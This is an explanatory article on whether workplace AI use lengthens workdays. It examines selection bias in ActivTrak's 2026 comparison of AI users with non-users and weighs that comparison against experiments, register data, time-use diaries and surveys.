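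## What comparing users with non-users can establish

ActivTrak's comparison establishes that, among the workers observed between April and September 2026, those with recorded AI use had longer average workday spans than those without. This is true whatever caused the difference. An employer worried about overwork could reasonably look at its AI users first. A company that had promised its staff shorter days from AI would find no sign in these averages that AI users have shorter workdays than their colleagues.

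Whether AI made anyone's day longer is a separate question, because it depends on how long the same people's days would have been without AI.

### The day without AI

Suppose Nina, the hypothetical analyst, uses a chatbot at work and her workday spans 8.5 hours on average. The effect of AI on her workday is the difference between those 8.5 hours and the span she would have had in the same months without AI. Nobody can observe the second figure. Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes and write them as *Y*(1), her span with AI, and *Y*(0), her span without it.

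For a whole group, the gap that ActivTrak measured splits into two parts:

observed gap = average effect on users + selection bias

In symbols, with *Z* = 1 for AI users, *Z* = 0 for non-users, and E for an average among the people named after the bar:

E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0] = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *Z* = 1] + (E[*Y*(0) | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y*(0) | *Z* = 0])

The right side comes from adding and subtracting the users' average day without AI on the left. The term in round brackets is the selection bias, the difference there would be between the two groups even if nobody used AI. Ding (2023) derives the same result in *A First Course in Causal Inference* and points out that without random assignment the bias can be arbitrarily large.

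The published averages are equally consistent with AI lengthening users' workdays, shortening them or leaving them unchanged. The AI users who averaged 9.1 hours worked 90 minutes longer than non-users, who averaged 7.6 hours. If those users would have averaged 8.6 hours without AI, then AI lengthened their days by 30 minutes and selection accounts for the other 60. If they would have averaged 9.1 hours anyway, AI had no effect on their hours. If they would have averaged 9.3 hours, AI shortened their days by 12 minutes.

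Epidemiologists often use "selection bias" in a different sense. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2020) describes the traditional meaning as a distortion that arises because the people in a study differ from those who could have been in it. ActivTrak's sample may have that problem too, since nobody outside the company knows how the Lab chose its 9,140 workers.

AI may also affect its current users differently from how it would affect people who don't use it yet. A consultant who writes all day and a receptionist who mostly greets visitors would probably not gain or lose the same amount of time. Even a perfect estimate for current users would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an employer gives AI to everyone else.

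The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people receive the treatment, as *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) sets out. This assumption can easily fail in an office. If Nina uses a chatbot to write three reports instead of one, a colleague who doesn't use AI has three reports to read, which lengthens the colleague's day and shrinks the gap between users and non-users. If Nina instead takes over some of the colleague's work, the colleague may go home earlier, and the gap grows even if Nina's hours stay the same.

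Ding recommends asking how one would run an observational study if a controlled experiment were possible. Here, the 467 companies could draw lots to decide which employees get AI tools. If everyone followed the assignment, then apart from chance, the two groups would have the same average workday without AI, so any gap between them would be the effect of AI. In the actual study, workers and their employers decided who used AI, for reasons that may have been closely related to the workers' hours.

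### Managers and clerks

AI users can have longer workdays than non-users even when AI has no effect on work time. In a hypothetical company, 100 managers all have 9-hour days and 100 clerks all have 7-hour days. If 90 of the managers and 30 of the clerks use AI, users average 8.5 hours a day and non-users average 7.25.

| | Managers | Clerks | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 90 people, 9 hours | 30 people, 7 hours | 8.5 hours |
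| Non-users | 10 people, 9 hours | 70 people, 7 hours | 7.25 hours |

AI users' days are 75 minutes longer on average, although AI doesn't change how long any manager or clerk works. Three quarters of the users are managers, compared with one in eight non-users, and managers work longer days. The job is a confounder, because it affects both AI use and work time.

Now suppose AI lets every user go home 15 minutes earlier. The users' average falls to 8.25 hours, which is still an hour more than the non-users' average. A journalist with only the two averages would report that AI users work longer, and a reader might well conclude that AI lengthens the workday, even though it shortened the day for every user.

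### Rival explanations and the patterns they predict

Gil gave three possible explanations for the result: people who already worked long hours are more likely to adopt AI, AI encourages people to take on more work, or sorting through poor AI output takes extra time. Confounders such as occupation could also explain it. All of these would produce the published gap, but they would leave different patterns elsewhere in the same records.

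| Explanation | Users' days before they adopted AI | Their days after adoption | Gap between colleagues with the same job and contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds tasks or checking | Like non-users' days | Become longer | Remains |
| Busy people adopt AI | Already longer | No lasting increase | Remains |
| Job, seniority, employer or part-time work drives both | Already longer | No change | Disappears |

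Some survey evidence suggests that AI adds tasks. In the Hubstaff poll that EconoTimes described, 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more work after they started using AI, and 26% said they spent the time they saved on additional tasks. The poll relies on people's own accounts of why they are busy, and expectations at work can rise for reasons other than AI.

The evidence on checking gives this explanation limited support. Workday's *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026), a release from a company that sells personnel and finance software, reported that employees lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to fixing poor output. Someone who saves an hour would then spend about 24 minutes on corrections and still be 36 minutes ahead. On those figures, the workday would grow longer only if checking took more time than AI saves, or if people took on more than 36 minutes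 of other work.

Busy people may be more likely to adopt AI, in which case long hours would lead to AI use rather than result from it. Someone with too much to do has more reason to try a chatbot than someone with a lighter workload. This can be a lasting difference between people, or it can vary from week to week, as when a worker turns to AI because of a deadline. Vaid and Whillans found a similar pattern in application switching: employees used AI on days that were already more fragmented than usual. If hours follow the same pattern, workday spans would start to rise shortly before a worker first used AI and fall again after the deadline. Someone comparing spans before and after adoption might then wrongly conclude that AI had shortened the day.

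Confounders can be characteristics of the person, the job or the company. Lazer and colleagues found that, besides the differences by education, income and seniority, men and workers aged 25 to 44 were more likely than others to report that AI saves them time. If these groups also use AI more and have longer paid workdays, they would contribute to the gap. Where people work may also matter. In ActivTrak's 2026 State of the Workplace report, remote-only employees had the most productive time, at 7 hours 1 minute a day, 25 minutes above the overall average.

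An employer can be a confounder if it expects long hours and also pushes AI. In that case, non-users at companies with many AI users would have long days too. If part-time work lowers the non-users' average, the distribution of spans should include a cluster of non-users at four or five hours, and full-time non-users would typically have spans about as long as those of full-time AI users.

Coordination work is a good candidate for a confounder in the study, though for application switching rather than hours. Sugue (2026) reported in *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* that operations managers, who tend to use browser-based AI, averaged 1.1 switches an hour but 4.1 during periods of heavy coordination. The higher figure is almost at the top of the range ActivTrak gave for users of browser-based tools. The amount of coordination in a person's work may therefore explain much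 of the switching that ActivTrak associates with the type of AI tool.

These explanations can all be true at once. In a 60-minute gap, part-time work might account for 25 minutes, differences between jobs for 20, busy people adopting AI for 10, and tasks that AI added for 5.

### When a steady rise would count as evidence

Researchers often look for a dose-response pattern, in which a larger dose goes with a larger effect. If workdays were longer at each level of AI use, from non-users to light, regular and heavy users, that pattern alone would not establish that AI was responsible.

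The company of managers and clerks can produce exactly this pattern without any effect of AI. Its 120 users only have to divide as follows:

| Group | Managers | Clerks | Average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 10 | 70 | 7.25 hours |
| Light users | 20 | 20 | 8 hours |
| Regular users | 30 | 10 | 8.5 hours |
| Heavy users | 40 | 0 | 9 hours |

The average day gets longer at every step because the share of managers increases. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) proves that, in general, a difference between neighbouring levels of a treatment is also the sum of an effect and a selection bias. Three comparisons may therefore agree in direction only because each contains the same bias.

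Sorting workers by minutes of AI use can also produce a rise in work time between groups by itself. The two people who both used AI for 5.2 minutes an hour landed in different groups because one had a longer day.

A steady rise would be stronger evidence if it appeared among people with the same job at the same company. It would be stronger still if individual workers' days grew longer when their AI use increased and shorter when it fell. It would also help if something other than the worker's choice determined how much they used AI, such as an employer buying plans with different usage limits for otherwise similar teams.

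The October figures don't seem to rise steadily with AI use, since heavy users were near the bottom of the range for AI users in after-hours work. That counts against the idea that every additional minute of AI use lengthens the workday, but it doesn't rule out an effect. For example, AI might slow beginners down while saving experienced users time.

The gap between non-users and light users is more informative. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers light, regular and heavy users, light users' days were at least 48 minutes longer than non-users', although they used AI for less than ten minutes a day. If AI caused the difference, each minute in an AI tool added almost five minutes to the day. Many light users probably used AI for far less than ten minutes, since most AI users in ActivTrak's earlier data spent under five minutes a day in AI tools.

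One would expect a large difference between people who never use AI and people who hardly use it if the two groups had different kinds of jobs or contracts. An effect of this size is still possible, because a short question to a chatbot can lead to an hour of extra work.

### Precision and bias

A difference between averages can be wrong because of chance or bias. More data reduces the error from chance but not the error from bias.

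Chance is a minor problem for the main finding. The earlier estimate that the sample was worth about 3,150 independent workers assumed a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' hours, which may be too low. Vaid and Whillans found that differences between organisations accounted for 19.6% of the variation in how fragmented people's computer use was, and lasting differences between employees for 35.8%. The rest was day-to-day variation, and averaging each worker over six months removes most of it. The organisations' share of what remains is 19.6 / (19.6 + 35.8), or about 35%.

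Their figures come from only eight organisations and concern application use, not hours, but they give an idea of how much worse the clustering might be. The margins of error below are for the gap between all users and all non-users, assuming that spans have a standard deviation of two hours and that 57% of the sample were non-users, as in July.

| Correlation between colleagues | Equivalent number of independent workers | 95% margin of error for the gap |
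|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,140 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1 | about 3,150 | 8 minutes |
| 0.2 | about 1,900 | 11 minutes |
| 0.35 | about 1,200 | 14 minutes |

Even a margin of 14 minutes is small compared with a gap of at least 48 minutes. These margins are probably too wide, because where users and non-users work at the same companies, some of what they have in common cancels out when the two groups are compared. The margin for a single group of users, such as the one that averaged 9.1 hours, could be wider if the group was small.

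A larger sample would not make the gap a better measure of the effect of AI. If the 200 managers and clerks were a random sample from a much larger workforce of the same kind, the 75-minute gap would have a margin of error of about 13 minutes. With 20,000 people, the margin would fall to a little over one minute, but the gap would still be about 75 minutes, even though the effect of AI in this example is zero.

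### Mauch's causal claim

ActivTrak's headline only describes a difference between the groups. The summary on the release's web page likewise refers only to how AI use "relates to" the length of the workday. Mauch went further in the release itself and made a causal claim, saying that the Lab's research "shows it contributes to longer workdays".

Tech Times UK wrote that the analysis does not establish that AI use causes longer hours, and that employees with long days may be more likely to adopt AI. Gil listed that possibility first among his explanations. Wilkins offered only explanations in which AI, or employers' use of it as an excuse, lengthens the day, and wrote that workers who had to adopt AI "are becoming less efficient as time goes on". The October figures can't support that claim, because they compare groups over the same months and don't show a trend or measure output.

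Mauch has a reasonable case. Her claim that AI "contributes" would be true even if AI accounted for ten of the 90 minutes and selection for the rest. She was also speaking of the Lab's research in general, which includes its March comparison of the same workers before and after they adopted AI. According to Fortune (2026), that comparison found no category of activity in which AI saved users time. Mauch also offered a plausible mechanism, telling Bloomberg that in an economy so driven by productivity, people who get some productivity want more. The Berkeley researchers whom Gil cites observed something similar at a technology company, where employees with AI took on a wider range of tasks and worked into more hours of the day, often without being asked.

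The after-hours result also supports her argument. Sugue reported that the study counted after-hours work on weekdays as productive screen time outside scheduled hours, so the heavy users' 18 extra minutes are not just longer breaks. At weekends, it counted only stretches of less than two hours, because longer ones might be part of a regular schedule. If heavy users often work half of Saturday, the 18 minutes don't include that time.

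Her best argument may be the size of the gap. If a confounder is a trait people either have or lack, the gap it creates equals the difference in how common it is in the two groups multiplied by the difference it makes to the day. For the managers and clerks, that is 62.5 percentage points times 120 minutes, or 75 minutes. A trait that adds one hour to the day could not alone produce a 90-minute gap, even if every AI user had it and no non-user did. To produce a 48-minute gap, it would have to be 80 percentage points more common among users. Remote work, with its 25 additional productive minutes, has far too small an effect to explain the result alone.

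Part-time work is a strong enough confounder, however. In the earlier example, a 20-point difference in the share of people working part-time created a 48-minute gap, so a 37.5-point difference would create a 90-minute gap. Several weaker confounders can also add up. People may also adopt AI because their days are long, and the calculation doesn't limit how much of the gap this reverse causation could explain.

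Mauch's statement could well be true, but the October comparison adds little support to it. The gap would look much the same if AI lengthened users' days by ten minutes, shortened them by ten or had no effect. The Lab's earlier results are another reason for caution, because in March 2025 ActivTrak put the gap at 8 minutes, rather than between 48 and 90. AI tools and the ways people use them have changed a good deal since then, but so has the sample, and the size of the gap may depend heavily on who is in the two groups.

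### Comparing people in the same job and company

The simplest improvement would be to compare AI users with non-users who do the same job for the same employer. In the example, managers who use AI work the same hours as managers who don't, and the same is true of clerks, so the 75-minute difference disappears.

An analyst can get a single figure for all users by weighting the non-users' average for each job by the share of users in that job. Three quarters of the users are managers, so they should be compared with 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 = 8.5 hours, not the 7.25 hours that non-users actually average. The users also average 8.5 hours, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

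The Lab had at least some of the information it needed for this. Sugue's article gives separate results for software engineers and operations managers, so the Lab must have known or inferred the jobs of some workers. It also knew each worker's employer. It could have published the difference in workday span between users and non-users among software engineers alone.

With 20 workers per company, many jobs would have only one or two people at each company, and these might all be AI users or all be non-users, leaving nobody to compare them with. The Lab could instead use a statistical model that adjusts for company and broad job category at the same time, but it would have to assume that a job has the same effect on hours at every company. The Lab should not adjust for things that AI may change, such as time in meetings or the number of tasks, because that could remove part of the effect it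 wants to measure.

Adjustment removes only the differences that the data contain. Two operations managers at the same company can have very different workloads, and the busier one may be the one who uses AI. Ding recounts a well-known test of adjustment, in which the economist Robert LaLonde used ordinary observational methods to try to reproduce the result of a randomised experiment on a job training programme. Many of the methods gave quite different answers from the experiment. Dehejia and Wahba later reanalysed the data with newer methods and came close to the experimental result. Adjustment can therefore work, but it is difficult to tell when it has without an experiment to check against.

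### The same worker before and after adopting AI

Following the same people over time controls for lasting differences between them, including unrecorded ones. For example, if a manager is equally ambitious before and after she starts using AI, her ambition does not by itself explain a change in her work time.

ActivTrak has the records to do this, as its March before-and-after comparison showed. A comparison group is still necessary, because everyone's hours change with the seasons and the state of the business. Suppose that the averages were as follows:

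| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who adopt AI | 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 hours 30 minutes | +10 minutes |
| Colleagues who never use it | 7 hours 36 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes | +4 minutes |

The adopters' days changed by 10 minutes and their colleagues' by 4, so the estimated effect of AI is 10 − 4 = 6 minutes. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, the adopters' days would have changed by the same 4 minutes as their colleagues'. Comparing the two groups only in the later period would show a gap of 50 minutes, 44 of which were there before anyone adopted AI.

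The assumption fails if people adopt AI because their workload has just gone up. One sign of this would be that the two groups' hours were already diverging in the months before adoption. Workers who leave are also a problem, because the method can go wrong when it uses only people with records in both periods, as *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* shows.

*Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) describes a bias that would arise here if the employees whose days AI lengthened most were also the most likely to quit. They would drop out of the data, and the estimate of how much AI lengthens the workday would be too low.

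People who stop using AI provide another way to test whether it lengthens the workday. In July, ActivTrak reported that over 82% of AI users continued using it from one quarter to the next, so fewer than 18% stopped. If AI lengthens the workday, their days should get shorter after they stop, but their days could also get shorter if they stopped because they had less work to do.

The Lab could publish the average span of people who started using AI during the study period, measured in the months before they started, next to that of people who never started. Readers could then see roughly how much of the gap existed before adoption. This would work only for recent adopters, and many of the heaviest users probably began long ago, perhaps before their employer installed the software.

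### Staggered rollouts

Companies often introduce AI tools one department at a time. If the IT department sets the order for reasons unrelated to workload, such as which floor gets new laptops first, the departments still waiting are a good comparison group for those that already have the tool. Choosing the order at random would be even better, because it would make the rollout an experiment.

The comparison should cover everyone in a department, whether or not they use the tool, because users are again self-selected. Suppose the average day in departments with access becomes 6 minutes longer than in those still waiting, and 60% of the staff with access use the tool. If access affects hours only through use, the effect is 6 / 0.6 = 10 minutes per user. Comparing whole departments also captures some of the effects on colleagues, such as time spent reading extra reports.

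ActivTrak would need to ask its customers for their rollout dates, or infer them from days when many people in a department open the same tool for the first time. It would also have to decide which rollouts to include before looking at the results. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) shows that choosing groups by how well their earlier trends match can introduce bias, because some unsuitable groups will match by chance. With 467 companies to choose from, ActivTrak could easily include some of these groups.

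### Active time as the outcome

All of these comparisons would be more informative if they measured active time as well as the workday span, because AI could lengthen the span while reducing the work. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey for Zoom in which 76% of AI users said they saved at least 30 minutes a day. Most used the time for a break, such as a gym class or an errand, rather than for more work.

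Suppose an employee used to work from 9:00 to 17:30 with half an hour for lunch, eight hours of work in all. AI now saves him 45 minutes of work a day, and he spends 1 hour 45 minutes at lunch and the gym. He still starts at 9:00 but leaves at 18:00, after 7 hours 15 minutes of work. His workday is 30 minutes longer from start to finish, even though he works 45 minutes less. In a study that measured only this span, he would count as evidence that AI lengthens the workday.

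Active time is an imperfect record of work, but using it would avoid this mistake. ActivTrak's product already calculates active time, so the study could report the averages for non-users and for each group of users by adding just one row to a table.

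## How studies with other designs compare

ActivTrak had measured the gap between AI users' and non-users' workdays once before and found a far smaller one. Its *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025) reported that AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer than other employees', based on data from 218,900 employees at 777 companies from January 2022 to December 2024. This comparison is the closest match to the October result and has the same main weakness, because both compare different people over the same period.

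Other researchers have used stronger designs, including random assignment and records from before and after people started using AI. None of them measured exactly what ActivTrak did, so their results can't be compared directly with ActivTrak's.

### Why the gap grew from 8 minutes

The October gap of 48 to 90 minutes is six to eleven times as large as the earlier one. AI tools can do much more in 2026 than they could in 2024, so a larger effect is plausible. But if AI had lengthened its users' workdays, their average would probably have risen.

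The 2025 report put the average workday at 8 hours 44 minutes and the share of employees using AI at 58%. If both figures describe the same people as the 8-minute gap, the averages for the two groups follow from them:

| | AI users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 report (derived) | 8 hours 47 minutes | 8 hours 39 minutes | 8 minutes |
| October 2026 study | 8 hours 24 minutes to 9 hours 6 minutes | 7 hours 36 minutes | 48 to 90 minutes |

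The non-users' day is 63 minutes shorter in the later study. The AI users' range runs from 23 minutes below their earlier average to 19 minutes above it. Most of the increase in the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the non-users' shorter day.

One possible reason is that AI spread to ordinary office workers, leaving a more unusual group of non-users. Suppose a fixed group of people with short days never uses AI, and everyone else works the same hours. As the share of non-users falls, the short-day group makes up more of them, so the gap grows. If that share fell from 42% to 20%, the lowest figure the Lab has reported since, the gap would rise from 8 minutes to 8 × 42 / 20, or about 17. With July's figure of 57% non-users, the gap would fall to about 6 minutes. The spread of AI can't explain the increase by itself unless people with short days also became much less likely than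 others to use AI.

A different sample is a more likely explanation, since the October study had less than a twentieth as many workers and may have included more part-timers. The Lab may also have changed how it calculates spans. If a new method shortened everyone's measured day by an hour, then after correcting for that, the non-users' average would have stayed about the same and the AI users' average would have risen, as it would if AI had a real effect. The July analysis found spans of around seven hours, so the Lab's averages can differ this much from one publication to the next.

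### ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison

For its March 2026 report, ActivTrak compared the activity of 10,584 workers at 376 companies in the 180 days before they adopted AI and the 180 days after. Their time in email rose by 104%, in chat and messaging by 145%, and in business management tools by 94%. Across all the work categories ActivTrak measured, the increases ranged from 27% to 346%.

Comparing workers with their own past removes lasting differences between people, but not the effects of anything else that changed around the time they adopted AI. A promotion, for example, could bring both more email and a reason to try a chatbot. Some workers may have been new to their jobs at the start of the first 180 days and had few colleagues writing to them. The records may have changed too. Recorded chat time could jump if an employer introducing AI also moved its staff to a new chat program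 or classified the old one for the first time.

The release gives no comparison group for these increases, but it does give one for focus time, which fell by 9%, or 23 minutes a day, among AI users and hardly changed among non-users. This comparison makes the focus-time finding better evidence. However, the focus figures may come from a different set of workers, because ActivTrak's footnote about the 180-day sample applies only to the increases in activity.

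The increases also seem too large to refer to total time. The smallest was 27%. Average productive time in 2025 was 6 hours 36 minutes a day, so an average worker who spent 27% more time in every category would gain 1 hour 47 minutes. Yet productive time across the whole workforce rose by 19 minutes between 2023 and 2025, while the share of employees using AI climbed to 80%.

ActivTrak may have averaged each person's percentage change, which can produce large percentages from small amounts of time. If one worker's daily email time rises from 10 minutes to 40 (up 300%) and a colleague's falls from 60 minutes to 30 (down 50%), the average change is a 125% increase, even though their combined time stays at 70 minutes a day.

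Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, quoted the report's conclusion: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." The data are more ambiguous than that, because they show time in programs, and the same release reports that AI users had 9% more days of "healthy utilization" than non-users. The release also omits how much the 10,584 workers' spans changed after they adopted AI, which would be the most useful figure for judging the October result.

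### Email when chance decided who got AI

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to the ideal described in the previous section. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers and randomly assigned half of them to get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft's products recorded what both halves did for six months.

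In the experiment, workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 11% from an average of 11.7 hours. In ActivTrak's before-and-after comparison, email time doubled. The two results can't be compared exactly, because ActivTrak's workers adopted AI later and used many different tools, but the experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect.

Many people with a licence rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect on regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They estimated that regular use cut email time by 3.6 hours a week. The two estimates imply that getting a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.29 / 3.56 = 0.36). The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved some, the true effect on regular users is smaller.

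Time spent on email outside regular hours also fell, by 18 minutes a week for everyone with a licence and by about 50 minutes a week for regular users. In ActivTrak's October study, heavy AI users did 18 minutes more after-hours work a day than non-users. That figure covers all after-hours work, not only email, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that an AI assistant leads people to spend more time on email in the evening.

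Regular users gained almost four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time. They define it as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the regular workday without any Outlook activity, so some increase was likely once people spent less time on email. A worker could spend such a block writing a report, chatting in Teams or taking a break.

The published results also don't include the length of the whole workday. Time in meetings and in Word hardly changed, so it is unclear where the hours saved on email went. In the companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) suggested that meetings may not have gotten shorter because AI summaries made them more useful, and people responded by moving more of their work into them. If the same happens with other tasks, people could save time on email without working shorter days.

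The experiment has other limits. Three of its four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Workers without a Copilot licence could still use ChatGPT, so the results show the effect of adding Copilot, which may be smaller than the effect of going from no AI to some. The experiment also took place when few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot and before AI agents were common in offices.

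### Hours before and after people adopted AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the measure most similar to ActivTrak's. It followed 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. Most of the developers adopted AI during the study, at different times, and 113 of those in the main analysis never did.

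After developers adopted AI, the time between their first and last recorded events of the day grew by about 40 minutes, close to ActivTrak's 48 minutes. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These results are the best evidence so far that a person's workday can get longer after they start using AI.

He and colleagues caution that the 40 minutes overstates the change in working hours. One reason is likely to be that AI made the developers produce more, and more events make a longer span even in a day of the same length. If *n* events occur at random moments in a workday of *L* hours, the average time from the first to the last is

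*L* × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

In an eight-hour day, the average time between the first and last event is 5 hours 20 minutes with five events and 6 hours with seven. Two extra events a day would therefore add 40 minutes to the measured span without anyone working longer. This problem affects ActivTrak's software much less, because it records activity throughout the day and would usually catch the first email of the morning.

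The company is also unusual, so its results may not be typical. It had no limits on AI spending and had publicly committed to a target, which could lead people to work longer with or without AI. He and colleagues estimate that extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

Their data also show how misleading a simple comparison of users and non-users can be. Before they adopted AI, the early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers. He and colleagues therefore never compared the two groups' levels of output directly. ActivTrak's October study directly compares the workdays of users and non-users.

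Danish records cover far more employers and show little or no change in hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations with many tasks suited to chatbots, such as accounting and teaching. They linked about 25,000 responses from late 2024 to an official register of every worker's monthly hours and pay, and compared how hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Two years after the launch, the estimated effect was close to zero, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2%, or about 9 minutes in a 7.6-hour day.

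The pay records show a gap much like ActivTrak's. Among workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4% more if it didn't. The whole difference was there before ChatGPT existed, though someone with only the 2024 figures might have concluded that AI raises pay.

The Danish result is strong evidence against a large effect on recorded hours up to the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about the span of the workday. The Danish tax authorities compile the register, which probably misses much of the unpaid work that salaried staff do in the evening and would also miss a longer lunch. The records end more than a year before ActivTrak's study began, so they can't show how newer AI tools affect hours.

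### Work time in occupations exposed to AI

The best-known evidence for longer days comes from diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, people record everything they did the previous day in a diary with 15-minute intervals. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used the diaries of 124,385 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023 in *AI and the Extended Workday*. A diary can separate work from lunch, and it includes work on paper or on a private phone. In these respects, it measures work time better than ActivTrak's software does.

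Because the diaries don't record who used AI, Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by their exposure to it, meaning how far AI could help with or take over their tasks. For the period around ChatGPT's launch, they compared 2022 with 2023, using an existing score based on whether ChatGPT could help people do each task more effectively. Weekly work time rose 3.75 hours more in an occupation three quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. Leisure fell by about the same amount.

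Using a measure based on AI patents, Jiang and colleagues found a difference of 2.25 hours a week between such occupations over the full twenty years. The difference fell to 1.15 hours when they looked only at changes within occupations.

The increase of 3.75 hours is surprisingly large for 2023, when most people didn't yet use AI at work. Even in August 2024, only 24% of American workers did, according to a survey that Dillon and colleagues cite. Suppose the share in 2023 was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If the additional users were the only people whose hours changed, each would have had to work 3.75 / 0.25 = 15 extra hours a week.

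It is more likely that something also changed for people who didn't use AI. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI makes it easier for employers to monitor staff and that competition passes the gains on to customers. Both could lengthen the workday of someone who doesn't use AI. They found a stronger relationship in states where people searched for ChatGPT more often, which supports a link to AI. But other things may have changed in exposed occupations between 2022 and 2023, such as a recovery in demand for certain kinds of office work, and two years of data make it hard to separate their effects from AI's.

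Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed workers about which tasks they use AI for and found that exposure scores explain only part of this use. An occupation with a high exposure score can therefore contain many non-users. If AI lengthens the workday of users and non-users alike in such an occupation, a comparison between individuals like ActivTrak's would miss the effect. Jiang and colleagues' finding about occupations could be correct and still explain none of the gap ActivTrak found.

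Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at whole occupations and found nothing similar in Denmark. Their 11 exposed occupations accounted for a stable 20% of all recorded hours before and after chatbots arrived. Both results could be correct if the extra American work was unpaid, because diaries include unpaid work and the Danish payroll-based register mostly doesn't.

### Busy workers and their hours

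Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers in Korea in May and June 2025 about both their hours and their AI use for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). People who had used AI in the past week estimated how it had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks. On average, they reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8%. These are users' own guesses, and about half reported little or no change.

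Suh and Oh also found that people with longer working weeks were more likely to use AI, even compared with others of similar age, education, income and occupation. Each additional 10 hours a week went with a 2.3-point higher chance of using it. This supports the idea that busy people adopt AI, and it allows a rough estimate of how much that could contribute to a gap like ActivTrak's. If weekly hours vary with a standard deviation of 10 hours (an assumption) and about half of workers use AI, the gap between users and non-users would be

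0.0023 × 10² / (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.9 hours a week,

or 11 minutes a workday. The tendency of busy people to use AI would then explain less than a quarter of even a 48-minute gap. Differences between jobs would come on top of this, because Suh and Oh adjusted for them and ActivTrak apparently didn't.

How workers use the saved time is less certain. Suh and Oh found almost no correlation between the time people saved and any change in their output, and concluded that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure during working hours. But when Humlum and Vestergaard asked directly in a survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Asking directly gives better evidence, though some employees may be reluctant to say they take more breaks, even in an official survey.

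The table gives the main results in minutes per workday. Weekly figures are divided by five, and percentages refer to the 7.6-hour day of people in ActivTrak's study who didn't use AI.

| Study | What it compares | Difference per workday |
|---|---|---|
| ActivTrak, October 2026 | Spans of AI users and non-users | 48 to 90 minutes longer |
| ActivTrak, March 2025 | Workdays of AI users and non-users | 8 minutes longer |
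| He and colleagues | Spans of developers' recorded events before and after adoption | About 40 minutes longer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Diary work time in more and less exposed occupations, 2022 and 2023 | 45 minutes longer |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Change in recorded hours of chatbot users and non-users | None found; at most about 9 minutes |
| Suh and Oh | Users' estimates of their working time with and without AI | 17 minutes shorter |
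| Dillon and colleagues | Email time with and without a Copilot licence | 15 minutes less email; whole day not measured |

The studies that found increases measured the span of the workday or used diaries, while those that used recorded hours or people's own estimates found no change or a decrease. AI may spread work over more of the day, including unpaid time, without adding much to payroll hours. But the studies differ in country, year and occupation, and those that found the larger increases have the weaknesses described above. With so few studies, the pattern may be a coincidence.

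### How AI might extend the day

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saw work spread in this way at an American technology company with about 200 staff, who had broad access to AI. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the Haas School of Business, observed employees for eight months, attending meetings, watching how people structured their days and conducting more than 40 interviews. Her co-author was Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor. Ye told Counts, a writer at the school, that they had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI would reduce or increase work.

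Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that would once have been someone else's or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

These habits would affect ActivTrak's measures in different ways. A prompt at lunch adds to active time but leaves the span unchanged. An evening prompt can add hours to the span, as Ines's late email did in the earlier example. Running several tasks at once would probably increase application switching, and ActivTrak found more switching among heavy users. Taking over colleagues' tasks could widen the gap between users and non-users.

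Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* that one employee told the researchers people expect to work less with AI, but "You just work the same amount or even more." However, Ye and Ranganathan did not measure anyone's hours or compare the company with a similar one without AI. Such habits may also appear first at a young technology company with enthusiastic staff. The study is good evidence that AI can extend work in these ways, but weak evidence about how often it does so elsewhere.

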